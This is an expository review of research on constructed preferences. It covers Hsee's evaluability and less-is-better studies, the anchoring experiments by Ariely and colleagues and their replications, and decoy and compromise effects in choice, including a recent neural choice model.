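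Nobody in these studies knowingly preferred less. As Hsee points out, each participant in the separate groups knew of only one option, so only the experimenter could see that one was better. Still, it is hard to derive a rate of exchange from the prices participants gave. In an example that Hsee and colleagues take from Desvousges and colleagues (1992), separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from drowning in oil ponds, and the averages were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. That works out to 4 cents a bird in the group with the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent in the group with the largest.

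### The replications

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the four 1998 studies in a preregistered experiment with 403 participants. They left out a second study on ice cream. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations. The replication measured the side-by-side effects slightly differently, so those are only roughly comparable with the originals.

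| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Alone: scarf seems more generous than coat | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Alone: smaller ice cream valued more | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Alone: smaller dinnerware set valued more | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Side by side: larger ice cream valued more | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Side by side: larger dinnerware set valued more | 0.37 | 0.09 |

All three surprising effects held up in the replication. But people who saw both dinnerware sets did not reliably offer more for the larger one (the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.05 to 0.23), a result that had seemed obvious. The summary of a 2025 conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, raises the possibility that the proposed mechanism is wrong. That may be too strong a conclusion, because comparison still removed the large advantage that the smaller set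 had when seen alone. The larger set's extra intact pieces were six cups and a single saucer, and a buyer who had no use for them, or disliked sorting out the broken pieces, could reasonably offer no more for it.

The hiring study gave a similar result. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated it with 896 Americans, using a salary scale with steps of $10,000. The candidate with better grades was well ahead when each person saw only one candidate (an effect of 0.46), but the two were level when people saw both (0.05). The preference did not reverse, although the side-by-side difference in the original had not been statistically significant either. In both studies, seeing both candidates mainly raised the experienced candidate's average offer, by $6,400 in the original and by about nine tenths of a step in the replication. The other candidate's offer fell by $1,500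 in the original and hardly moved in the replication. Wong and Feldman suggest that views of such candidates may have changed since the 1990s, or that the 5-point grade scale, no longer usual in America, may have confused people.

The replications support the claim that comparing options leads people to give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone. Whether the extra weight is enough to reverse the ranking depends on the options and on who is judging them.

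### The bets again

If people usually compare bets when choosing but not when pricing, evaluation mode might also explain the classic reversals between bets. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, had people either choose or name selling prices, and varied whether they judged the bets separately or in pairs. In both tasks, those who judged bets separately preferred the long shots and those who judged them in pairs preferred the safer bets, so the classic reversal disappeared when the evaluation mode was the same.

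This conflicts with the later experiments by Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, in which reversals were just as common when a second gamble was on the screen, perhaps because participants were still pricing one gamble and only glanced at the other. Schmeltzer and colleagues had people evaluate the pair. Evaluation mode can't account for every reversal, though. In the road safety study, people who filled in a missing figure saw both programmes, as the choosers did, but their answers still favoured the other programme. Hsee and colleagues therefore present evaluability as an addition to compatibility and prominence.

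### Which answer should count

If people prefer one option when they see both side by side and the other when they see each alone, a shop, hospital or government has to decide which preference to follow. The same problem arises when people judge AI outputs, because they can either compare two outputs or rate one at a time.

The argument for comparing options is that it gives people information they want. Nobody who could see both ice creams would have a reason to pay more for the smaller one. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study by Frisch and Jones (1993), in which people recalled one decision that had turned out very well and one that had turned out very badly. The decisions differed most clearly in whether people had considered alternatives beforehand. This is modest support, since people who regret a decision may also be more likely to remember rushing it.

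However, people compare options in the shop but usually live with only one. Hsee and colleagues imagine two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and the other ugly but with slightly better sound. Customers can hear the difference in the shop, so many buy the ugly pair. At home they have nothing to compare the sound with, but they see the speakers every day. Hsee makes the same point about a novelist who can publish only one of two versions of a book. A critic who reads both may recommend the version that readers would enjoy less, because readers will see only one.

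Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, generalised this, claiming that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to their happiness. The bias should affect differences of degree, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, but not differences of kind, such as selling 80 copies or none. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. The book-selling study replicated, including the finding of no bias between 0 and 80 copies. The other study, which involved copying and pasting 10 or 25 positive or negative words, did not replicate. Because the book sales were imagined, the first study shows that people who compare outcomes expect a bigger difference than people who consider only one, but not how big the difference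 would feel to an actual author. The claim that comparison misleads people about their future experience therefore has less support than the claim that it changes their judgements.

Even if distinction bias is real, some differences between options still matter to a person who lives with only one of them. The owner of the 10,000-entry dictionary has no other dictionary at home, but will notice whenever a term is missing. The number of entries affects the owner without any comparison, so the side-by-side price is the better guide. The loudspeakers differ in a way that the owner can hear only by comparing them, so there is a stronger case for relying on the separate judgement. The choice between the two judgements depends on whether the attribute that people find hard to judge will make a difference to them later, and we can't tell that from either mode of evaluation.

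People also judge options that have effects they will never feel. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* starts from the idea that donors can easily judge a charity's overhead ratio but have little sense of what counts as good cost-effectiveness. It predicts that overhead will guide donations to charities seen alone and that cost-effectiveness will count for more when donors compare charities. How a donor feels about one charity is a poor reason to ignore how many people another would help. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports three studies, with 500 participants in total, on which cancer treatment programmes people thought it more ethical to fund. People gave survival more weight, relative to quality of life, when they saw programmes side by side than when they saw them one after another. A patient has only one treatment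 and can't feel a few extra percentage points of survival, yet those points are worth having. Pain is easy to judge alone and the patient does feel it, so a comparison that leads people to give it less weight could also mislead them. Hsee and colleagues limit their argument for separate evaluation to decisions whose main purpose is a good experience.

### Missing knowledge or a missing preference

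The students who priced the dictionaries may already have had a settled preference and lacked only the knowledge to apply it. In the formula above, k could be the product of two quantities: how much a student values a more complete dictionary, and how much the student can infer about completeness from the number of entries. Seeing a second dictionary would raise only the second quantity, so a student's price could change while the preference stayed the same. The CD changer results support this account, because people who knew the range gave nearly the same prices in both modes. Hsee also predicted that people in the ice cream business would value the larger serving more even when they saw it alone, because they know what 8 ounces is worth. That would fit the discovered reading, because experience would be teaching people to connect the numbers to something they already care about.

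But people can learn only how an option ranks from a range. A buyer who learns that 0.003 per cent is close to the best on the market still doesn't know whether anyone can hear the difference from 0.01 per cent. The range can also change the rate. Hsee and colleagues argue that applicants with admission test scores of 610 and 590 will seem further apart if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800, since 20 points is a fifth of the narrower range and a twentieth of the wider one. Beattie and Baron (1991), whom they cite, found that changing the range affected judgements only of unfamiliar things. People seem to have their own standards for familiar attributes and to rely on the context for a standard when an attribute is unfamiliar.

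This is close to the partial reading. Everyone in the CD changer study knew that less distortion was better, so the direction of the preference was settled, but they had no firm idea how much a given reduction was worth. A sharper test would tell people what the numbers mean in practice, such as how many of the terms a music student looks up are in each dictionary, and then vary the range. If the rate at which they traded one attribute for another stayed the same, they had only lacked facts, but if it still changed with the range, they had no settled rate.

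Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation when the attribute is money. In a study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements side by side, 75 per cent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues reply that people don't know whether $600 is a good settlement until they see another. But business students showed the same reversal with job offers that traded salary against equal treatment, and Hsee and colleagues concede that those students had some idea of normal salaries. Bazerman and colleagues later proposed that people comparing options favour what they think they should want, here the larger sum, while people judging a single option are influenced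 more by what they do want, which is not to get less than the neighbour. If so, these people understood both considerations but had no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

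## Random numbers and stated prices: the social security number experiment and its replications

In Hsee's CD changer experiment, one sentence of real information about the range of distortion on the market changed what people offered. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether people's prices would also follow a number unrelated to the product. Such a number is an example of an anchor, which is a number or starting option that people see before making a judgement and that pulls the judgement towards itself. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. Estimates followed the number on the wheel. Those people were guessing at a fact they didn't know, whereas Ariely and colleagues asked people what things were worth to them.

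### Six products and two digits

The participants were 55 MBA students at the first meeting of a market research course. They saw a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates, all without prices. The products' average retail price was about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 25 became $25. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay. The purchases could be real. A random draw decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count, and a buying version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure applied to the stated maximum.

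Students with higher digits offered more for every product. The table shows the average offers for four of them.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
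| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Each fifth contained only 11 students, so the averages for each fifth are rough. Comparing the upper and lower halves of the class is more reliable. Students in the half with higher digits offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those in the lower half, depending on the product.

The digits had much less effect on how students valued similar products relative to each other. More than 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the large majority valued the rare wine above the average one. In every row of the table, the average offer for a keyboard was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the average offer for a trackball, with no steady trend. The digits therefore hardly affected how many trackballs a keyboard was worth to students, even though the dollar amount they would pay for a keyboard more than tripled across the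 table.

### How a first answer narrows the range

Ariely and colleagues explain both results with an example. A student whose number ends in 25 would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, but has no exact price in mind. At $60 she would refuse both bottles. At $25 her ranges don't settle the answer, but she has to give one, and she says she would buy the average bottle. Since the rare wine must be worth more to her than the average one, the highest prices she then names must both be above $25, with the higher price for the rare wine. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the later answers are consistent with one another but depend on a starting point that could easily have been different.

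They don't specify how she makes the first choice. Suppose that students decide as if by tossing a coin, then name the middle of the remaining range. For the average wine, a student who faces $25 will name $27.50 after a yes and $15 after a no, or $21.25 on average. A student who faces $10 will name $20 after a yes and $7.50 after a no, or $13.75 on average. The higher number raises the average offer by $7.50.

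Suppose instead that every student has a settled maximum price, and that these maximums are spread evenly between $5 and $30. Four in five students would accept a price of $10, and only one in five would accept $25. But the average of the prices they then stated would be $17.50 whichever price they were asked about first, because the first question would not have changed what anyone was willing to pay. An effect of the digits on stated prices is therefore evidence against the retrieved reading, provided that students don't take the digits as a clue to what the product is worth.

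### An annoying noise

Wine and keyboards have shop prices, and students might have treated even an irrelevant number as a hint about those prices. Ariely and colleagues therefore used something people could try beforehand that had no market price. They had 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), listen to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They then asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another the same question about 50 cents, and asked a third neither question. Over nine rounds, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise, and the computer drew real offers from a distribution that everyone could see.

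People who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 43.9 cents for those who had seen no number. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, despite all the practice people had at pricing the noise. Across all the groups, people asked for about 28 cents for 10 seconds of noise, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were much the same whichever number they had started from.

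In another experiment, 90 students priced noises lasting up to ten minutes. The anchor was the first three digits of each student's social security number, so that 678 became $6.78. Students with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with lower numbers asked for $3.55. The order of the noises also affected prices. For the same 300-second noise, students who had started with 100 seconds asked for $5.56, while those who had started with 600 seconds asked for $3.65. Both groups had adjusted their first prices in the right direction, but those first prices had differed too little given the gap between 100 and 600 seconds.

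If people followed whichever number they had heard last, their later answers would have no connection with the first. To test this, Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different noises, paired with questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the third noise, students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, although they had just been asked about 10 cents. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just been asked about 90. The students also gave yes-or-no answers to each offer. On the first noise, 55 per cent accepted 10 cents and 73 per cent accepted 90 cents, a gap that chance could explain in a group of this size. On the third noise the figures were 41 and 82 per cent, as if the students had by then acquired a price to compare the offer with.

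### Rankings and direct trade-offs

The 90 students who priced the longer noises also ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their digits had no detectable effect on where they ranked it. The anchor also didn't clearly affect whether they preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. People seemed to know roughly how bad the noise was compared with other annoyances, and the anchor seemed mainly to affect how they converted that judgment into a price.

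Another experiment complicates this account, because it involved no money. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and heard the noise. They then said whether they would rather drink a medium-sized portion or listen to the noise for one minute (half of them) or three minutes (the other half). After that they made a long series of choices between drinks of various sizes and noises of various lengths, one of which would be carried out. To avoid the drink, people who had first considered one minute would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise, compared with 162 seconds for those who had considered three minutes. Both groups would accept more noise to avoid a larger drink. The anchor roughly doubled a trade-off between two experiences that everyone had just sampled. But it was still a number on the same scale as people's answers, and the tasks in which anchors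 had no effect asked for a ranking or a plain choice.

### Why consistent choices don't prove a prior preference

An economist who saw only how people's prices rose with the length of the noise could draw a supply curve that was accurate for those people on that day. But a different anchor would have produced an equally neat curve at a different height, so the curve would not show that they had a settled dislike of noise. Ariely and colleagues point out that people who remember all their earlier choices and want to avoid contradicting them will never violate transitivity (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they will prefer A to C), however they made the first choice. They also cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product when its price rose.

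People's later answers would therefore be consistent whether they retrieved their preferences or constructed them. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary something irrelevant before the first answer and compare people who saw different versions. A person's purchase record can't provide that comparison because each person has only one history.

Repeated bidding in a market doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the first price people consider. In another experiment, 53 students bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid for hearing the noise. The three lowest bidders listened and received the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a price of 10 cents and others a dollar. For the 60-second noise, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the gap between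 the two kinds of group remained. Tufano later found the same pattern with vinegar. The pattern fits poorly with Plott's hypothesis that practice brings out people's own values.

### The repeats with consumer goods

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports four experiments in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students pressed a key to generate a random number between 0 and 99 and copied it onto their answer sheets. In the experiment closest to the original, 78 students stated the most they would pay for six products, and the correlations between number and price were all close to zero. In two others, students named selling prices for similar products, and in each case only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. In the last, 108 students set selling prices for simple lotteries,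 and the random number had no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that the anchoring effect was real but small. In the first selling experiment, students with the highest numbers asked for more than those with the lowest for all six products, which would be unlikely if the numbers had no effect.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the two teams had obtained such different results. Ariely's team had used social security numbers in a class, and Fudenberg's had used computer-generated numbers in a laboratory with students recruited by email. Yoon and colleagues crossed these differences in one experiment with 116 students, some of whom used their social security digits while others drew from a deck of 100 numbered cards. A second experiment, with 82 students, described the task to one class as a lesson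 in measuring demand and to another as an experiment. The four experiments in which students said what they would pay for a cordless keyboard can be compared directly:

| | Students | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | $16 | $56 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | $31 | $28 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 | $37 | $48 |
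| Yoon and colleagues, second experiment | 82 | $27 | $55 |

Across all six products, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents in the first of Yoon's experiments and 23 cents in the second. Where the number came from, how the students were recruited and how the task was described made no significant difference, but with groups this small, the experiments could have missed a moderate one. A third experiment with 216 students gave each product its own random price and asked about half the students to recall what they had paid for similar things. Each extra dollar still added 26 cents, and recalling past purchases did not reliably weaken the effect. Yoon and colleagues then pooled 30 product results from their own three experiments and other teams' studies. They found an average correlation of 0.27 and no sign of publication bias.

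### The repeat of the noise experiment

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the main noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the original sound. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 19.6 cents. The difference was in the expected direction but about half as large in percentage terms as the original, and it wasn't statistically significant. Both averages count any price above 100 cents as 101, as Ariely and colleagues had done. Without this step, they were almost identical.

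The result is weak evidence against the original. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.19 to 0.71), while Maniadis and colleagues estimate that the original effect was 0.94 (interval 0.50 to 1.38). The intervals overlap, and nobody can make a closer comparison because the original data are lost.

Maniadis and colleagues also offer a general reason to be careful with a surprising first result. Let π be the share of the hypotheses tested in a field that are true, let the power be the chance that a study detects a true effect, and let α be the chance of a false alarm, usually 5 per cent. The probability that a statistically significant finding is true is then

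power × π / [power × π + α × (1 − π)].

With π at 10 per cent and power at 80 per cent, a statistically significant finding has a 64 per cent chance of being true. If ten teams test the same idea and one finds an effect, that chance falls to 22 per cent, but if three find it, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The original article offered stronger evidence than a single result would, because its six experiments agreed and most were well beyond the usual significance threshold. However, one team ran all six, and a team's habits in designing or analysing studies can affect a whole series. The independent replications by Yoon and colleagues therefore considerably strengthen the case that an arbitrary number can influence the prices people state.

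### A die in the participant's own hand

The largest single test of a visibly random anchor found no significant effect. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave 316 participants in Amsterdam a bottle of wine that had cost either €6.00 or €7.50, without telling them the price. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell the wine for that amount, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Participants with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with lower rolls asked for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each extra euro rolled was associated with a selling price 2 cents higher (95 per cent interval −10 to 14 cents). The top of that interval is below the 19 to 26 cents per dollar that Yoon and colleagues found, although their students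 were buying and these participants were selling.

Ioannidis and colleagues think that the die explains the result. They collected experiments with real incentives from papers that cite Ariely and colleagues, and sorted them by whether participants could have taken the number as information. Some anchors were informative, such as a suggested donation. Others were questionable, because participants might have taken them for a hint that the experimenter didn't intend. Social security digits are in this group, since about a third of participants in a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson said they thought the digits were informative. Anchors in these two groups had a clear effect, which was larger for unfamiliar goods, such as foul drinks and noises, than for familiar ones. Plainly random anchors had no effect on either kind of good. People may therefore follow an arbitrary number only when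 they mistake it for information, in which case their error is a false belief about the product or its price.

This explanation has two weak points. All the evidence on plainly random anchors came from only two papers, one by Ioannidis and colleagues and the other by Fudenberg and colleagues. And in Yoon's experiments, numbered cards influenced the students who drew them about as much as social security digits influenced the students who used those. Ioannidis and colleagues count Yoon's experiments as questionable because the instructions never ruled out a link between the number and the true price. That may be right, but students seem unlikely to have taken a card drawn from a deck as expert advice. A direct test would have people roll a die or draw a card for the same products, then ask them whether they thought the number meant anything.

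### What else separates strong from weak results

The studies also differ in whether the random prices are ones people might actually pay. Yoon and colleagues looked at where $25 and $75 fell among the offers for each product. For a box of chocolates, 91 per cent of offers were below $25 and 99 per cent below $75, so nearly every student would have found both prices too high. For the keyboard, the figures were 24 and 91 per cent. Anchors had more effect on products like the keyboard, where many offers fell between the two prices. Fudenberg's products had the smallest share of offers between the two prices, which may partly explain that study's weak result. It can't explain the Amsterdam result, because people valued the wine at about €6 and the die produced prices both above and below that.

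Familiarity with a good predicts anchoring less well than one might expect. Fudenberg and colleagues suggested that anchors fail with lotteries because people are used to risky choices, while Ioannidis and colleagues classed the same lotteries as unfamiliar goods. Keyboards and wine are familiar by any definition, yet they showed the largest effects in 2003 and none in Los Angeles or Amsterdam. The laboratory setting doesn't explain the difference in results either, since Yoon's students followed the anchors both there and in class. Effects tend to be small where people make real payments in ordinary settings. In a large set of field experiments by Jung and colleagues, customers saw a suggested amount and chose what to pay, and higher suggestions raised payments by about 13 per cent.

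Wider research on anchoring also suggests that an effect as large as the one in the social security experiment would be unusual. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes from judgements of every kind, including estimates of facts. The average effect was large, at 0.83 standard deviations, and stayed large after they allowed for publication bias. But it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had a financial incentive to answer well. The social security experiment had real incentives and used a number that was meant to be arbitrary.

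### What trading did to the price of wine

After the die rolls, the Amsterdam participants traded the wine in groups of two or eight, once as a buyer and once as a seller, and could see each other's bids. They then named their lowest selling price again. Ioannidis and colleagues had planned to test whether trading would weaken the anchor's effect, but they found no such effect in the first place. Trading still seemed to change the prices. Participants who had asked for less than others in their group raised their price by €0.62 on average, and those who had asked for more lowered it by €1.23. People in groups of eight gave less weight to their own earlier price than people in pairs did.

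After trading, people's prices for an ordinary bottle of wine moved towards those of strangers. Discovering their own values would not by itself explain this movement, which looks more like the shaping that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden described. Yet Ioannidis and colleagues note that people may have used the bids to estimate what the wine cost in the shops. Someone willing to sell a bottle for roughly what it would cost to replace has a stable rule and needs only the shop price to apply it. The experiment also lacked a group that named a price twice without trading in between, so some of the change may have come from people answering more carefully the second time.

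### How much of the original claim survives

Ariely and colleagues wrote that their students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve personal values for ordinary products". The later evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. A random number had essentially no effect on the prices the Amsterdam participants named, and even where anchors worked, raising the anchor by a dollar usually raised the price by only about 20 or 25 cents. Values that people already had could therefore still have strongly influenced their prices. But an effect of that size would be hard to explain if every buyer had an exact maximum price and knew that the number was irrelevant.

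The noise experiments are harder to explain by a mistaken hint, because participants had heard the noise and it had no shop price to guess. They might have taken a sum of 50 cents as a sign of what the experimenter thought fair, but it would be strange to infer this from their own social security numbers. Maniadis and colleagues repeated the version in which the experimenter chose the sum. An equally close repeat of the version with the students' own digits, using more people and the Amsterdam die alongside the digits, would better test whether people lack a money value for something they fully understand.

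The partial reading best fits the results for ordinary goods. Students agreed on which keyboard or wine was better, and random prices had less effect when almost everyone would have found them too high. We would expect this if people had a range of acceptable prices and took cues only inside it. However, the evidence comes from the spread of offers across a whole group, which can be wide even if each member has an exact price. A fair test of the partial reading would begin by asking each person which prices they were sure about, and none of these experiments did.

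## Adding a third option: decoy and compromise effects, and the case for stable preferences

Suppose a tenant is choosing between a flat 20 minutes from work at 1,400 a month and one 45 minutes away at 1,000. The agent then mentions a third, 25 minutes away at 1,450. It is farther from work than the 20-minute flat and costs more, so anyone who wants a short commute and a low rent should reject it. But it is closer to work than the 45-minute flat, so that flat doesn't beat it on both attributes. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy. The option that beats it on every attribute, here the 20-minute flat, is the target, and the other is the competitor. In the decoy effect, or attraction effect, more people choose the target when the decoy is on the list.

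The compromise effect comes from adding an extreme option instead of an inferior one. Suppose the agent's third flat is 10 minutes away at 1,800. It lies on the Pareto front, and a tenant who hates commuting might take it. But it also makes the 20-minute flat the middle option, which tends to make that flat more popular. Both effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But unlike a random number, the third flat is a real offer, and people might have good reasons to take it into account.

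### The original experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Two numbers described each option. These were the beers in one example, with four possible decoys:

| | Price of a six-pack | Quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
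| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy with lower quality | $1.80 | 40 |
| Decoy with much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 |
| Decoy with a higher price | $2.20 | 50 |
| Decoy with a higher price and lower quality | $2.20 | 40 |

Without a decoy, 44 per cent of students chose a particular one of the two cars. When a decoy made that car the target, 66 per cent chose it. Across the six products, a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although only about 2 per cent of choices went to the decoy.

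People with fixed preferences could not produce this rise. If every student has a settled ranking of all the beers, a new beer can take buyers away from the target but can't bring in any, because a student who ranks the competitor above the target will still do so. The target's share can only stay the same or fall, however much the students' rankings differ. This condition is called regularity, and in 1977 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce had described it as the only general property of choice probabilities that the evidence had not yet contradicted.

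Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. In 432 of 552 cases (78 per cent), they made the same choice as before. In 69 cases they switched from the target to the competitor, and in 40 cases they switched from the competitor to the target. The decoys therefore made no visible difference to most individual choices. Some students may have repeated the choices they remembered, which would hide part of the effect.

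Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. A decoy with a quality of 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which could make the competitor's 20-point lead seem smaller. But a decoy with a quality of 30 should then have a larger effect, and both kinds raised the target's share by about 13 percentage points. Decoys with a higher price added only 4 percentage points, and those with both lower quality and a higher price added 8. Another explanation is that people may compare the options in pairs and favour the one that wins most often. Choosing between the target and the decoy is easy, while any comparison with the competitor requires a trade-off.

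In a well-known 1992 experiment, Tversky and Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, demonstrated the compromise effect. People choosing between a $170 camera and a better $240 one split evenly. When the choice also included a $470 camera, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. If everyone had a fixed ranking, adding the $470 camera could not have increased the share of people choosing the $240 one.

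Simonson and Tversky suggested that people compare the rates at which options trade one attribute for another. Moving from the 45-minute flat to the 20-minute one costs 16 a month for each minute saved, but moving from the 20-minute flat to the 10-minute one costs 40, which makes 16 seem cheap. A tenant who knew that a minute was worth 15 a month to them would make neither move.

### Writing a context effect as a formula

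In the value function used for the flats so far, an option's value depends only on its own rent and commute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, present a neural network model of choice that lets it depend on the other options as well. They start from an older decomposition of the utility of option j in choice set S:

u(j, S) = v(j) + Σ v(j | k) + Σ v(j | k, l) + …

The first term, v(j), is the option's own value. The second adds up the effect on j of each other option k, and the third adds up the effect of each pair of other options beyond their separate effects. Larger sets add terms for groups of three or more. A decoy effect is a positive v(j | k), where k is an option that j beats. The compromise effect needs a positive v(j | k, l), because an option is in the middle only if there is another on each side of it. If every term except v(j) is zero, the other options don't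 affect how j is valued.

A tenant with w = 15 values the 20-minute flat at −1,700 and the 45-minute flat at −1,675, and so slightly prefers the farther one. The decoy, at −1,825, is worse than both. If its presence adds 40 to the value of the 20-minute flat and changes nothing else, that flat rises to −1,660 and the tenant chooses it instead.

The model then converts utilities into probabilities:

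P(j, S) = exp(u(j, S)) / Σ exp(u(k, S)), summed over every k in S

If one unit of utility is worth 50 a month in rent, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Two flats | Decoy added, no context effect | Decoy added, context effect of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, 1,400 | 38% | 37% | 56% |
| 45 minutes, 1,000 | 62% | 60% | 42% |
| 25 minutes, 1,450 (decoy) | – | 3% | 2% |

Only differences in utility affect these probabilities. Adding 40 to the 20-minute flat's utility gives the same probabilities as subtracting 40 from the utility of each of the other two. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether the decoy made one flat more attractive or the other two less attractive, and Zhang and colleagues estimate only relative effects.

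They fitted DeepHalo to several sets of real choices. For shopping trips around San Francisco, the prediction error on new data was 1.726 for a standard model without context effects, 1.569 for a model with effects of single options and 1.526 for DeepHalo. Restricting DeepHalo to effects of single options and pairs hardly worsened its fit.

However, a context term that improves predictions for a population doesn't prove that any individual's preferences changed. Zhang and colleagues also test the model on an imaginary drinks market in which Coke and 7-Up each get half the sales when they are the only products. When Pepsi joins them, Coke falls to 1 per cent and 7-Up stays at 50. The model represents this as a strong effect of Pepsi on the utility of Coke. But the same sales would result if half the buyers always wanted a cola and nearly all of them had always preferred Pepsi.

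The same caution applies to the real data. For journeys in London, DeepHalo reduced the error from the standard model's 0.864 to 0.643, but a flexible model without context effects reduced it to 0.683, about four fifths as large an improvement. A rise in an existing option's share when another option is added, as in the beer and car experiments, is better evidence of context effects because fixed rankings can't explain it.

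### Photographs, drinks and supermarket wine

Most early decoy experiments described each option with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. In one, 256 people chose between apartments that differed in floor space and view, shown in a photograph. The decoy was slightly smaller than the target and had a dirty window. The target's share was 43 per cent without the decoy and 48 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

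None of the 19 studies by Frederick and colleagues produced a reliable decoy effect. In 14 of them the target's share fell, partly because some people chose the decoy. The only clear result was the opposite of a decoy effect, with a bottled water's share falling 18 points when an unappealing brand was added to the list. Among people who tasted the drinks, the share choosing grape Kool-Aid fell from 53 to 39 per cent when a watered-down version was also available. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate any of five earlier studies that had found decoy effects with realistic options.

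They then tested the role of numbers directly, using two bets with similar expected values. In the first experiment, one bet offered a 73 per cent chance of $197, and the target bet offered a 28 per cent chance of $516. The decoy offered a 23 per cent chance of $507. Some people read the probabilities as percentages, while others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. The second experiment used smaller prizes.

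| | Probability shown as | Chose the target, no decoy | Chose the target, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 507 people | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second experiment, 791 people | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy worked only when people read numbers. The table also shows that, without a decoy, far fewer people chose the target when they read its probability as a number. With a decoy, the target was about equally popular in both formats. The format therefore changed how people weighed chance against money even without a decoy, which is another failure of procedure invariance.

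In a 2014 reply, Huber, Payne and Puto argued that decoys have little effect on people who already have a clear preference between the target and the competitor, and that they matter when prior preferences are weak. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this reply and note that researchers had studied only people who were close to indifferent. The argument explains why adding a bruised apple doesn't lead people who prefer oranges to choose apples. The partial reading predicts the same pattern. The argument explains the bets less well, because the bets were the same in both formats. Unless researchers measure the strength of people's preferences beforehand, they can attribute any missing effect to strong preferences.

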